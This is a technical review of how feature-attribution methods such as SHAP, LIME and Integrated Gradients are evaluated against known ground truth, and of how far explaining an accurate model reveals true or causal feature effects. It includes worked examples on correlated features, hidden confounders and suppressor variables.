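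Ordinary training can produce such a model. Many training procedures penalise large weights by minimising the error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. This total is 4λ for the formula's weights, 2 and 0, and 0.02 + 2λ for the weights 1 and 1. If λ is above 0.01, x₁ + x₂ has a lower total than the true formula. Both models belong to the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict about equally well on the same data.

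Checking predictions on more rows would not reveal the difference. On the row (1, −1), the model predicts 0 and the formula gives 2, but such a row would essentially never occur with a correlation of 0.99.

Scoring explanations against the formula can also hide a method's mistakes. A method that returned (2, 0) for this model would be wrong about the model but would get a perfect score. Conditional Shapley values almost remove the disagreement, since they are (1, 1) for the model and (1.01, 0.99) for the formula. But the model and the formula use different features, so such similar values can't show which features the model uses.

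Rahnama found that it can be hard to tell whether the method or the model is at fault in OpenXAI's clusters. A trained network separated one cluster from others using a feature that the ground truth marks as irrelevant in that cluster. Tests with people have a similar problem. If participants can't predict a model's output from its explanation, the explanation may be poor, or the participants may not understand the task.

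In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) point out that a model can predict well without following the intended reasoning. They recommend white-box checks, in which the tester reads the correct explanation from the model itself. This requires a model with a known structure, which the tester can train or write by hand.

### Reading the answer from a simple model

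Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, used logistic regression and naive Bayes. The probability that a logistic regression predicts is not a sum of feature contributions, but its log odds are:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = w_0 + \sum_m w_m x_m.$$

They therefore had LIME and SHAP explain the log odds, and took w_m x_m as the true contribution of feature m. Naive Bayes treats the features as independent within each class, so its log odds are also a sum with one term per feature. Each term measures how much more likely the feature's value is in one class than in the other.

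The worked example is a logistic regression trained on x₁ AND x₂, with an intercept of 0.69 and a weight of 0.422 on each feature. The model gives "true" a probability of about two thirds or more on every row, so it gets three of the four rows wrong, including (1, 0). On that row, the true contributions are 0.422 and 0, and they correctly describe how the model reached its prediction even though the prediction is wrong.

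In *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023) added linear regression and extended the test to 40 tabular datasets, most of them real. They measured the Spearman correlation between the sizes of the attributions and those of the true contributions.

| Model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.885 | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression | 0.258 | 0.212 |
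| Naive Bayes | 0.137 | 0.228 |

They concluded that both methods pass this basic check for linear regression and often fail it for the two classifiers. But the log odds of a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, just like the prediction of a linear regression. LIME and Kernel SHAP receive only the function, so the type of model can't explain the gap between the first two rows.

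The tables probably matter more. For logistic regression, LIME averaged 0.84 and SHAP 0.68 on the six classification tables with only numerical features. On the other 14, which have at least one categorical feature, both averaged 0.01, about what random rankings would score.

Part of the problem is how the test defines ground truth. The model receives each category as a column of ones and zeros. Suppose one of these columns has a weight of 2, and 60% of borrowers have a one in it. For a borrower with a zero, the ground truth w_m x_m is 0, but the exact Shapley value is 2 × (0 − 0.6) = −1.2. The test would count this correct Shapley value as an error.

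This mismatch is unlikely to explain an average of 0.01, because the two definitions still agree on the standardised numerical features in the same tables. There may also be a fault in the processing, since LIME's score for logistic regression on the Titanic passenger table was 0.779 in 2021 and −0.017 in 2023.

The breakdown w_m x_m, which Rahnama and colleagues argue is the only one the model itself uses, depends on where each feature's scale starts. If an analyst measures income from its average instead of its minimum, the income term changes on every row, even though an adjusted intercept keeps all the predictions the same. When Rahnama and colleagues rescaled features to run from 0 to 1 instead of standardising them, LIME's average for logistic regression fell from 0.497 to 0.150, while the models' accuracy hardly changed. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box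 Models* (2018) makes the related point that even a model built only from additive components has no unique additive explanation if those components are correlated.

Taking the ground truth from the model therefore removes one possible cause of a bad score, but that ground truth or the scoring can still be wrong. Rahnama and colleagues recommend the test only as an early filter. They think a method that fails on a simple model is very unlikely to work on a complex one, but may still fail on the complex model even if it passes.

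### Generated rules and formulas

Guidotti (2021), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, generated transparent classifiers whose reasons for each decision are known by design. For example, if a classifier rejects anyone with more than three missed payments and less than two years in the job, that rule is the correct explanation for every applicant it rejects.

Guidotti also built classifiers from mathematical formulas. As Rahnama describes it, the procedure finds the point on the decision boundary closest to the row being explained and uses the formula's slopes there as the true attributions. Rahnama includes this approach among those that leave it unclear whether the method or the model is at fault. That is right if the tester trains another model on the generated data, but a tester who explains the generated classifier directly avoids the problem.

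Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, object that a slope can have the opposite sign to a contribution. In the credit example, years in the job has a slope of −1. An applicant with two years in the job is three years below the average, so this feature adds 3 to the score. A method that correctly reports +3 would not match even the sign of the slope.

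They generated 2,000 formulas instead, each a sum of parts that use one or more features. The features are independent and evenly spread between −1 and 1. The true contribution of each part is its value for a given row, so the tester doesn't need to train a model or calculate slopes.

The explanation methods in the test give each feature one number, its attribution, but a part such as x₁x₂ has one value for two features. The MatchEffects algorithm links each part to the features it uses, then compares totals within each linked group. For x₁x₂ + x₃, it compares the sum of the attributions for x₁ and x₂ with the value of x₁x₂, and the attribution for x₃ with the value of x₃.

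The methods also measure contributions from different starting points. SHAP values start from the average prediction, so Carmichael and Scheirer add back the average true contribution. In the credit example, the Shapley value for missed payments was 4 and the average contribution is 2 × 4 = 8. Their sum is 12, the applicant's actual term in the formula. This correction avoids the mismatch in the logistic-regression test.

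All five methods failed to return an explanation for some of the formulas. Carmichael and Scheirer discarded 16 formulas that produced invalid numbers. They report these success rates:

| Method | Models explained |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 91% |
| Partial dependence | 82% |
| MAPLE | 80% |
| SHAPR | 40% |
| LIME | 39% |

MAPLE and SHAPR ran out of time or memory. LIME, SHAP and partial dependence typically failed because they evaluated the formula where it was undefined, for example by taking the logarithm of a negative number. Carmichael and Scheirer count these failures against the methods, but they may matter less in practice because most trained models return a number for any numerical input.

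The missing explanations also make the average errors hard to compare. LIME's average error fell as the number of features grew, but only because the larger models it could explain were simpler. The other methods' errors grew as the models had more features, more interactions and more features per interaction. SHAP had the smallest errors overall.

The grouping gives SHAP an advantage. Exact interventional Shapley values always add up to the correct total within each group. But an explanation that gave x₁ all the credit for x₁x₂ would also have the correct total, so the test can't show whether a method divides an interaction sensibly. In one of the example formulas,

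$$x_1 + e^{x_4} + \log(x_1x_4) + \frac{x_4}{x_1},$$

the shared features link all the parts into one group. The test then checks only whether the attributions add up to the prediction. Carmichael and Scheirer recognise this risk and report a separate score for how closely the features in each part match those in the explanation. The score is 0.5 when a method explains x₁x₂ with one number for each feature.

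They also trained additive models on real tables of house prices, criminal defendants and credit applicants. They measured errors by cosine distance, which is 0 when two sets of contributions point in the same direction. SHAP's average error was at most 0.003 on every table, while LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. They could use SHAPR only on the house-price table, where its errors were 0.111 and 0.209.

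SHAPR had outperformed SHAP in XAI-Bench, where the ground truth was conditional Shapley values. Here the additive parts correspond to the interventional values that SHAP estimates, so the different definition of ground truth probably explains much of why their ranking reversed.

An error on a single feature can have serious consequences. One input feature of a neural network trained on the house prices was based on the proportion of Black residents in each town. SHAP recovered how this feature affected the predicted price, while MAPLE missed the effect and LIME captured only its average.

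The test needs a model that splits into separate parts. In an ordinary neural network, where all the features may interact, MatchEffects would put everything into one group. Carmichael and Scheirer nevertheless argue that if a method fails on additive models, it should not be expected to do well on networks with more interactions.

### XAI-Units and its handcrafted networks

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small neural networks by hand and paired each network with its own synthetic dataset. Each pair isolates one behaviour, as a unit test in software checks one function. A failure should be easier to trace to its cause than in a network that combines several behaviours.

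| Behaviour | What the network does | Possible real case |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | adds up the features, each times a weight | a simple risk score |
| Cancellation | a yes-or-no feature removes the effect of a numerical one | a fever drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring |
| Interaction | a yes-or-no feature changes the weight of a numerical one | salary matters differently for young and old borrowers |
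| Meaningful zero | a value of 0 changes the output | a heart rate of 0 |
| Irrelevant evidence | some features raise every class's score equally | a symptom equally common in every disease |
| Shattered gradient | the slope jumps where the output barely changes | a charge that starts at a threshold |

The library also includes networks for Boolean formulas. For comparison, Lee and colleagues trained ordinary networks with three hidden layers of 100 units on 2,600 rows from each dataset. They repeated each experiment five times and tested the explanations on 1,000 rows.

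The table below shows the mean squared error of the attributions, with the handcrafted network first and the trained network second. The last row shows the networks' own prediction errors.

| Method | Weighted sum | Cancellation | Interaction | Meaningful zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.175 / 0.061 | 0.000 / 0.089 | 0.000 / 0.351 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.000 / 0.006 | 0.175 / 0.108 | 0.000 / 0.124 | 11.899 / 0.953 |
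| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.000 / 0.345 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 / 0.002 | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.000 / 0.301 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.000 / 0.218 |
| LIME | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.179 / 0.253 | 0.099 / 0.104 | 0.000 / 0.247 |
| Prediction error | 0.000 / 0.006 | 0.000 / 0.160 | 0.000 / 0.032 | 0.000 / 1.100 |

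Every method explained the weighted sum almost perfectly. The other results need more care because they depend on how the benchmark defines ground truth.

**Cancellation.** These networks use ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A simple example of cancellation is the unit ReLU(x − 10c), where x is between 0 and 1 and c is either 0 or 1. It returns x when c = 0, and 0 when c = 1.

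For the row x = 0.5, c = 1, the output is 0. The benchmark calculates ground truth by setting c to 0 and then x to 0. The first change raises the output to 0.5, so c gets an attribution of −0.5. The second lowers it back to 0, so x gets 0.5. Gradient methods give both features 0 because a small change to either leaves the output at 0. Integrated Gradients does the same here because the output stays at 0 along the path from the baseline (0, 0) to the row.

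Exact Shapley values average over both orders, which gives 0.25 for x and −0.25 for c. These are halfway between the gradient methods' zeros and the ground truth, so their squared error would be a quarter as large, about 0.044 instead of the reported 0.175. Shapley sampling scored 0.055, so most of its recorded error may come from the benchmark's fixed order. Kernel SHAP estimates the same values but scored 0.470, which suggests a large estimation error.

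In the interaction test, the benchmark removes the numerical feature x before c. Suppose the weight of x is 2 when c = 0 and 5 when c = 1, and the row is x = 1, c = 1. Setting x to 0 lowers the output from 5 to 0, and changing c afterwards has no effect. The ground truth is therefore 5 for x and 0 for c, and c gets no credit on any row even though it changes the weight. The exact Shapley values are 3.5 and 1.5, so a perfect Shapley calculation would have an error on this test too.

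Lee and colleagues say that a good method should give credit to a meaningful zero, such as a heart rate of 0, but they calculate ground truth by replacing each feature with 0. This replacement doesn't change a feature that is already 0, so the benchmark sets its true attribution to 0. The near-perfect scores on the handcrafted network therefore don't show that the methods recognise meaningful zeros. To credit a heart rate of 0, the tester would need to compare it with another value, such as 70.

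The shattered gradients test has no ground truth, so it measures how much an explanation changes when the row changes slightly. For ReLU(x − 100), moving x from 99.99 to 100.01 raises the output by only 0.01, but input-times-gradient jumps from 0 to 100.01. Shapley sampling was the most stable method, scoring 0.825 on the handcrafted network and 0.999 on the trained one, while input-times-gradient scored 1.896 and 96.579. However, the slope of ReLU(x − 100) does jump at 100, so an unstable explanation can still describe the slope accurately.

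### Do handcrafted networks resemble trained ones?

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that results on handcrafted networks may not carry over to real ones, and their own results support this. With cancellation, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the handcrafted network but only 0.060 on the trained one, although the trained network was less accurate. They suggest that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer of the gradients disappear. If so, the handcrafted network makes the method look worse than it usually is.

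The interaction test has the opposite problem. Integrated Gradients had no error on the handcrafted network and an error of 0.084 on the trained one. The method evaluates the network at values of c between 0 and 1, which no row contains. If the handcrafted network computed x(2 + 3c) at those values, Integrated Gradients would return 3.5 and 1.5 on the row above, the same as the Shapley values. Because it scored perfectly instead, the network must compute something else between 0 and 1. A method can therefore score differently on two networks that agree on every possible row.

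Lee and colleagues defend the approach by arguing that only a synthetic model is guaranteed to behave as the ground truth assumes. This addresses whether the method or the model is at fault, but it doesn't show that the results apply to trained networks. They also say that the behaviours imitate real situations, but the cancellation and interaction results suggest that scores depend on how a network implements a behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

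Their remaining argument is that the library includes trained networks for comparison. This helps where the results on trained and handcrafted networks agree, as they did for Shapley sampling, which had similar errors on both for cancellation and interaction. But the trained networks are scored against the ground truth for the handcrafted ones, so an error could again come from either the method or the network. On meaningful zeros, most methods' errors rose from almost zero on the handcrafted network to between 0.2 and 0.4 on the trained one, which had a prediction error of 1.1. The network may have caused much of that increase. A tester could instead calculate new ground truth by intervening on the trained network's inputs.

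Handcrafted networks are easier to justify when the aim is to find software errors, because correct software should work on any network it supports. Lee and colleagues found one such error in Captum's version of DeepLIFT. In the irrelevant-evidence test, some features add the same amount to every class's score, so they don't affect the predicted probabilities and should get no credit. DeepLIFT's designers recommend explaining the class scores and then subtracting each feature's average contribution across the classes. If a feature adds 3 to every score, its average contribution is also 3, so its adjusted contribution is 0.

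Captum made this adjustment when users explained the probabilities but not when they explained the scores, the reverse of what the designers recommended. On the handcrafted networks, the mean squared attribution on the irrelevant features was 62.9 with Captum's default, 0.991 when Lee and colleagues explained the scores without the adjustment, and 0 when they explained the scores with it. On the trained networks, Captum's default had an error of only 0.002, so a test that used only trained networks would probably have missed the fault.

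## Can explaining an accurate model reveal the true feature effects in the data?

An explanation of an accurate model often ranks the features in roughly the right order. But it can get the direction of a single feature's effect wrong, and it can't establish that a feature causes the outcome. Many researchers draw these conclusions from explanations anyway. Wang and colleagues found that 42.5% of 181 business papers treated SHAP or LIME output as evidence about the data, though the share was lower in leading journals, at 16.1%.

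The papers claim that a feature raises or lowers the outcome, that it matters more than another feature, or that it is among the few that matter most. For example, one paper recommended that hotel managers plan their services around the features that SHAP identified as drivers of guest satisfaction. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes auditing a model from learning about the process behind the data, two goals that such papers tend to merge.

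### Direction alignment and strength alignment

Wang and colleagues use two measures to compare explanations with a known data-generating process. Direction alignment is the share of explained rows on which the explanation gives a feature the correct sign:

$$\text{direction}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Bigl[\operatorname{sign}\,e_j\bigl(x^{(i)}\bigr) = \operatorname{sign}\,\beta_j\bigl(x^{(i)}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

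Here n is the number of rows, eⱼ is the effect that the explanation gives feature j, and βⱼ is the feature's true marginal effect, meaning how much the outcome changes per unit of the feature. Strength alignment compares rankings. The tester applies the same explainer E to the trained model f and to the true function g, and calculates the rank correlation between the two sets of feature strengths:

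$$\text{strength} = \operatorname{Spearman}\bigl(E(f),\,E(g)\bigr)$$

For example, suppose a lender approves a loan when g = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ is positive, and a model has learned f = 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.5x₃. If the features are independent and average zero, the Shapley values for the row (1, 1, 1) are (3, 2, 1) for the true function and (2, 3, −0.5) for the model. The model has the right sign for x₁ and x₂ but not for x₃, so the average direction alignment is 2/3. It also swaps the order of the two strongest features, so the strength alignment is 1 − (6 × 2)/(3 × 8) = 0.5. If the features are also normal with equal variances, this model still classifies 82% of applicants correctly.

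Correct Shapley values can still score badly on direction alignment, because a contribution can have the opposite sign to the slope, as it can for years in the job in the credit example. If the features are distributed symmetrically, even perfectly calculated values would match the sign of the effect on only half the rows. In the 2024 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues generated 100 tables with linear rules, independent features and no noise. When there were more than 20 features, raw SHAP values had the correct sign less than half the time on average. Correct Shapley values would also score about one half, although the paper described the result as worse than guessing.

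Later experiments in that version divided each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean, which turns the contribution back into a slope. On a simulated loan table with ten features, this raised the average rank correlation with the true effects from near 0 to about 0.6. The signs became more accurate for credit score but less accurate for being married and having a cosigner.

### What the 81 datasets showed

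The current version of the study uses 81 simulated datasets with 5,000 rows each. Wang and colleagues varied the number of features, the correlation, the nonlinear terms and the interactions, each at three levels, and generated one dataset for each combination. They searched for accurate models on each dataset and explained 100 test rows per model.

Average alignment was high, but the worst cases were near 0.5. That is no better than guessing for direction. Random strength rankings average zero, so a strength score of 0.5 means the ranking partly matches the true one. With five features, an explanation scores 0.5 if it swaps the first-ranked feature with the third and the fourth with the fifth. An analyst who used that ranking to report "the most important driver" would name the wrong feature.

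More accurate models had better explanations. For SHAP, a 0.05 increase in accuracy was associated with a 0.104 increase in direction alignment, or about ten more correct signs per hundred. In the 2024 version, a neural network that separated good applicants from bad ones almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.99) still produced explanations with some wrong signs.

One reason is that a weak feature has little influence on accuracy. If the true rule is 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.2x₃ and the model learns 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.2x₃, it classifies about 96.5% of rows correctly but has the wrong sign for x₃ on every row. In a real table, the 3.5% of rows it misclassifies could easily pass for noise. High accuracy therefore gives less assurance to a researcher studying a small effect than to one studying the dominant feature.

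Low accuracy is also hard to interpret on real data. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it definitely shows the model has failed to represent the true process. That holds if the outcome has no noise. But if every applicant has either a 30% or a 70% chance of repaying, even the true function predicts only 70% of outcomes correctly, and its explanation would still be perfectly aligned. The relation between accuracy and alignment in a simulation therefore doesn't establish a minimum accuracy for other datasets.

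Correlation between features also lowers alignment, because a model can shift weight from one feature to the other with almost no loss of accuracy. The 81 datasets test this only narrowly, since each has at most one pair of correlated features. When the correlation strength is 1, one feature is an exact copy of the other. No amount of data can then determine how to divide the weight between them, so the weight on the copy could be zero, positive or negative. Real tables often contain groups of related columns, such as several measures of debt, and the averages from the 81 datasets probably understate the problem for such tables.

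### What strength alignment measures

Strength alignment applies the same explainer to both functions, so an error that affects both equally doesn't lower the score. For example, an explainer that ranks features by their position in the table, regardless of the model, returns the same ranking for f and g, so its strength alignment is always 1. In a less extreme case, where the outcome is x₁x₂, LIME might score high only because it missed the interaction in both functions.

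The measure therefore mainly reflects how far the trained model differs from the data-generating process, along with any random error in the explainer. This is worth measuring, since an analyst wants to know whether explaining the model is a good substitute for explaining the true process. But a high score doesn't show that the explainer is accurate. Direction alignment does compare the explanation with the true effects, so it can detect errors in the explainer, but it doesn't show whether a mismatch comes from the explainer or the model.

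Neither measure tests whether the effect sizes are right. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) shows this for several scores based on signs and ranks, using linear models with two positive coefficients. These scores favour the same explanation whenever the first coefficient is larger than the second, whether it is slightly larger or a thousand times larger. Strength alignment has the same limitation because it compares only ranks.

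### Stronger models and other definitions of importance

*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) asked a similar question about variable importance across a whole table. Tabular foundation models are neural networks that are trained on many other tables and can then predict new rows from labelled examples without being retrained. The study compared two of them, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three kinds of boosted trees and a linear model, the elastic net.

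They specified four things that an analyst might want to recover. Structural importance is whether the best possible prediction requires the feature. Marginal importance is how much the feature improves predictions on its own, and conditional importance is how much it improves them when all the other features are already included. Shapley importance is the improvement from adding the feature, averaged over all orders in which the features can be added. Their example is an outcome Y = ZW plus noise, where Z and W are independent and a third feature, Q, is only a proxy for Z. If Z, W and Q have variance 1 and the correlation between Z and Q is 0.9, the correct answers are as follows.

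| Feature | Structural | Marginal | Conditional | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | yes | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| W | yes | 0 | 1 | 0.635 |
| Q | no | 0 | 0 | 0.135 |

Z and W have identical roles in the formula, but W has over five times the conditional importance because Q can largely replace Z. Q correctly receives some Shapley importance even though it isn't in the formula, since it helps predict Y when W is known and Z isn't. Every number in the table is correct, but an analyst who read it as a list of the variables in the formula would be wrong about Q.

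The simulations crossed two sample sizes (200 and 1,000 rows), two numbers of features (10 and 50), three correlations (0, 0.5 and 0.9) and four types of outcome, with 50 repetitions of each combination. The foundation models and boosted trees were good at identifying the features in the formula. When the researchers ranked features by how much the error rose after refitting the model without each one, and kept as many as the formula contained, 94% to 99% of the selected features were correct for linear and threshold outcomes. For outcomes made only of interactions, 79% to 83% were correct. With random selection, 30% would usually be correct.

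The elastic net did well on the linear and threshold outcomes, but only 36.5% of its selections were correct for the interactions, which it can't represent. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that better models give better explanations.

On nonlinear outcomes, Shapley importance had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the true importance, both for the foundation models and for the boosted trees. This is better than it looks, because the ranking left out the six noise features among the ten, and two of the remaining four had exactly equal true importance. Any estimate that separates those two can score at most about 0.95.

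More accurate models sometimes identified important features less often. On the interaction outcomes, the foundation models had about half the avoidable prediction error of the boosted trees on average. But with 1,000 rows, 50 features and a correlation of 0.9, they identified the features with conditional importance less often, at 67% and 57% against 75% for the trees. Some of the comparisons that favor the foundation models may be unfair to the trees, because Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tuned the trees once on all the features and reused those settings when refitting on fewer.

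These results are also somewhat optimistic for real data, because the Shapley estimates filled in missing features from the exact normal distribution that had generated them, which an analyst would have to estimate. The study also reports the total error in feature importance without separating the error due to the model from the error in estimating how important each feature is to the model.

### Comparing ten equally good models

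With real data, nobody can calculate alignment, but an analyst can check whether the explanation depends on which accurate model training happened to produce. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models F as

$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon) = \{f \in F : \text{expected loss}(f) + \text{penalty}(f) \le \varepsilon\},$$

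where the penalty discourages complicated models and ε is the highest total that still counts as good. The set depends on both choices. A larger ε admits more models, and a class of small decision trees leaves out any neural network that predicts just as well.

Wang and colleagues tested a practical version by explaining ten similarly accurate models for a dataset and measuring how much the explanations agreed. The table gives the correlation between this agreement and the alignment.

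| | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement and strength alignment | 0.792 | 0.695 |
| Agreement and direction alignment | 0.326 | 0.217 |

If the relationship is linear, knowing how well the SHAP explanations agree narrows the spread of likely strength alignments by about 39%, but narrows the spread of likely direction alignments by only about 5%. The diagnostic therefore helps in deciding how much to trust a ranking, but helps little in deciding whether an effect is positive or negative. This difference may be partly because direction alignment was usually high, which left less variation for agreement to predict.

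If ten models give ten different rankings, at most one can be right, so the analyst should not report any of them as a finding about the data. If the models agree, they may all share a mistake. In the earlier example, y = 2x₁ and x₂ has a correlation of 0.99 with x₁. Ten ridge regressions with a penalty of λ = 0.1, each trained on a large sample, would all have weights of about 1.04 and 0.86. Their explanations would all show x₂ as nearly as important as x₁, although x₂ has no effect in the formula. This agreement comes from the penalty, not the data. Using ten models of different types would be a better test than retraining one type ten times, but different types can also share a bias.

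Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated, no feature ranking can reflect the model, stay the same after retraining, and put every pair of features in order. Suppose two features are interchangeable, so that some good models rely more on the first and others more on the second. A ranking that stays the same and orders the pair must contradict one group of models. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that changed when only the random training seed changed.

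Their remedy is to average the SHAP values of at least 25 models and report a tie when the average difference between two features is small compared with its variation. This removes the randomness of a single training run but doesn't necessarily bring the explanation closer to the data-generating process. If x₁ produces the outcome and x₂ is a copy of it, the stable result is a tie, even though the formula for the outcome uses only x₁. Wang and colleagues also tried averaging explanations across accurate models, but the main text and appendix of their current version disagree on whether it raised or lowered SHAP's direction alignment. Their results therefore don't support recommending averaging as a way to get the signs right.

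### Features that nobody measured

The four properties that Wang and colleagues varied do not include a missing feature, and agreement between models is no protection against one. Suppose debt counselling lowers a borrower's arrears by 1 per session and financial distress raises them by 3 per unit:

$$y = -x + 3u,$$

where x is counselling and u is distress, both with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. If the table has no column for distress, the best prediction from counselling is −x + 3 × 0.5x = 0.5x. Every accurate model will learn that more counselling goes with more arrears, and every correct explanation will report a positive effect. Ten models would agree perfectly on the wrong sign.

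Donnelly and colleagues show something similar on credit records from the company FICO. They measured a feature's importance by how much a model's error rises when the feature's values are shuffled, and calculated the range of that importance over all near-optimal small decision trees. When the share of a borrower's accounts that carry a balance was the only feature, its range was clearly above zero. After they added more features, its range included zero. An analyst who had only the first feature could not have learned this by comparing good models.

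Their method, UNIVERSE, widens the range to allow for hidden features. For each possible value of a hidden feature, there is a version of the true function that uses only the observed features. The analyst states the largest error that any of these versions might have across the whole table, and the method includes every model whose error is no larger. It then widens the range again to account for sampling error and for differences between the groups that the hidden feature separates.

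To test this, Donnelly and colleagues kept the real features of four tables, including COMPAS and FICO, but replaced the outcomes. They split each table in two at random, used a different decision tree to generate the outcomes in each half, and hid which half each row belonged to. The full method's ranges contained the true importance more often than the 80% target. However, the researchers gave the method the correct values for how much the hidden feature mattered, which an analyst working with real data would have to guess.

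The analyst's guess about hidden features can change the conclusion. On the FICO data, where the best accuracy was 71%, a risk score from outside agencies was important to every near-optimal tree. If the analyst makes a large enough allowance for hidden features to include models with 68% accuracy, the range of the score's importance includes zero. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that other information, such as income, might replace the score.

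### From a feature's effect to a cause

In a simulation, the tester knows that changing x₁ changes the outcome because the tester wrote the formula that way. The model learned only from the table, which may be compatible with several causal structures, so recovering x₁'s effect from the model isn't enough to establish that x₁ is a cause.

Suppose a lender's table records reminder letters, x, and arrears, y. The data could arise in two ways. In the first, letters come first, with variance 1, and y equals x plus noise of variance 1. In the second, arrears come first, with variance 2, and the lender sends letters in response, so that x equals y/2 plus noise of variance ½. If everything is normal with mean zero, x and y have the same joint distribution in both cases. The best prediction of y from x is therefore x in both, and the correct explanation of that prediction is also the same. But sending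 one more letter raises arrears by 1 in the first case and has no effect in the second.

A test that used the first version would give this explanation a perfect score, but we couldn't tell from that score which version produced a real lender's table, and collecting more rows wouldn't help. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their marginal effects are descriptive and become causal only under extra assumptions, such as that no relevant variable is missing. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen likewise say that their importance measures describe predictive information, not the results of interventions.

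Published papers often ignore this limit. Sarpong and Commey list claims they found in applied work, including that a feature caused a prediction to be positive and that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by its attribution. The second claim is false even as a description of the model. In the credit example, missed payments have a Shapley value of 4, but one more missed payment raises the score by 2. An attribution can have a causal interpretation if the model is close to the true conditional average and the user already knows which variables influence which, since the explanation doesn't supply that knowledge.

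*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that better models and better explanations would not close this gap. Suppose one model uses a genuine cause and another uses a proxy that matches the cause in every population anyone can test. Their predictions are identical, so no accuracy check can distinguish them. A perfect explanation would show that the models use different features, but not which feature is the cause. To find that out, researchers would need a case where the cause and the proxy differ, and they would have to know enough about the subject to create or find one.

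Their argument concerns claims about mechanisms, so it does not rule out more modest uses. If a hospital only wants to predict who will be readmitted, a stable proxy may work well. Wang and colleagues accept explanations as a source of hypotheses to be tested by other means. Oh and Jin are slightly stricter. They require even a hypothesis to have some support from existing theory, evidence from comparable systems or a feasible test, because an explanation lists coincidental patterns that help prediction alongside real causes. In the letters example, the lender could run such a test by withholding reminders from a random group of borrowers and comparing their arrears with everyone else's.

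## Should a feature unrelated to the outcome receive credit?

An explanation of a model should credit every feature that changes its predictions, even one unrelated to the outcome. But many users take that credit to mean that the feature itself is related to the outcome, which is false for a suppressor variable. Researchers disagree about whether explanation methods should prevent this misreading by giving suppressors zero credit.

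Suppose a company wants to estimate the weight of a truck's cargo, y, from the weight of the loaded truck, x₁, and the weight of the same truck when empty, x₂. If the company assigns trucks to loads at random, x₂ is independent of y, so knowing only that a truck weighs 8 tonnes empty doesn't help predict the weight of its cargo. But x₁ − x₂ predicts y exactly on every row, and it gives x₂ a coefficient of −1.

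The outcome is y = s, where s is the signal. The feature x₁ = s + d is the signal plus noise, and x₂ = d is the noise alone. s and d are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The best prediction from x₁ alone is x₁/2, which has a mean squared error of ½. The best prediction from x₂ alone is the average of y, which has an error of 1. With both features, the error is 0.

The suppressor is informative only in combination with x₁. If two trucks both weigh 20 tonnes loaded, the one that weighs 12 tonnes empty carries less cargo than the one that weighs 8 tonnes empty. Causal researchers call x₁ a collider because both the cargo and the truck's empty weight affect it.

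Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may be associated with blood pressure but not with age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model then uses age to correct the blood pressure reading.

### A classifier with correlated noise

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what common explanation methods return in a slightly more general case. The outcome y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

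$$x_1 = y + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2.$$

The noise terms η₁ and η₂ are jointly normal and independent of y, with mean 0, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation c. The best guess of η₁ from x₂ is c(s₁/s₂)x₂. Subtracting it from x₁ leaves

$$r = x_1 - c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\,x_2,$$

which equals y plus leftover noise with variance s₁²(1 − c²). The leftover noise is independent of x₂, so r contains everything the two features reveal about y. Comparing the normal densities centred at +1 and −1 gives the log odds:

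$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid x)}{P(y=-1\mid x)} = \frac{(r+1)^2-(r-1)^2}{2s_1^2(1-c^2)} = \frac{2r}{s_1^2(1-c^2)}.$$

The best classifier therefore predicts +1 whenever r is positive, and its weights have the ratio w₂/w₁ = −c·s₁/s₂, as in the paper. In one of the paper's settings, s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, so the ratio is −1.01 and the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than that of the only informative feature. Adding the suppressor raises the accuracy from 86.8% with x₁ alone to 96.9%.

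The table shows how much credit x₂ gets when the weights are scaled to 1 and −k, where k = c·s₁/s₂.

| Method | Credit for x₂ |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −k |
| LIME | roughly proportional to −k |
| Interventional Shapley value | −k·x₂ |
| Partial dependence | a line with slope −k |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline x′ | −k(x₂ − x′₂) |
| Conditional Shapley value | −½k(x₂ − the average of x₂ given x₁) |
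| Permutation importance | 2c²s₁² |
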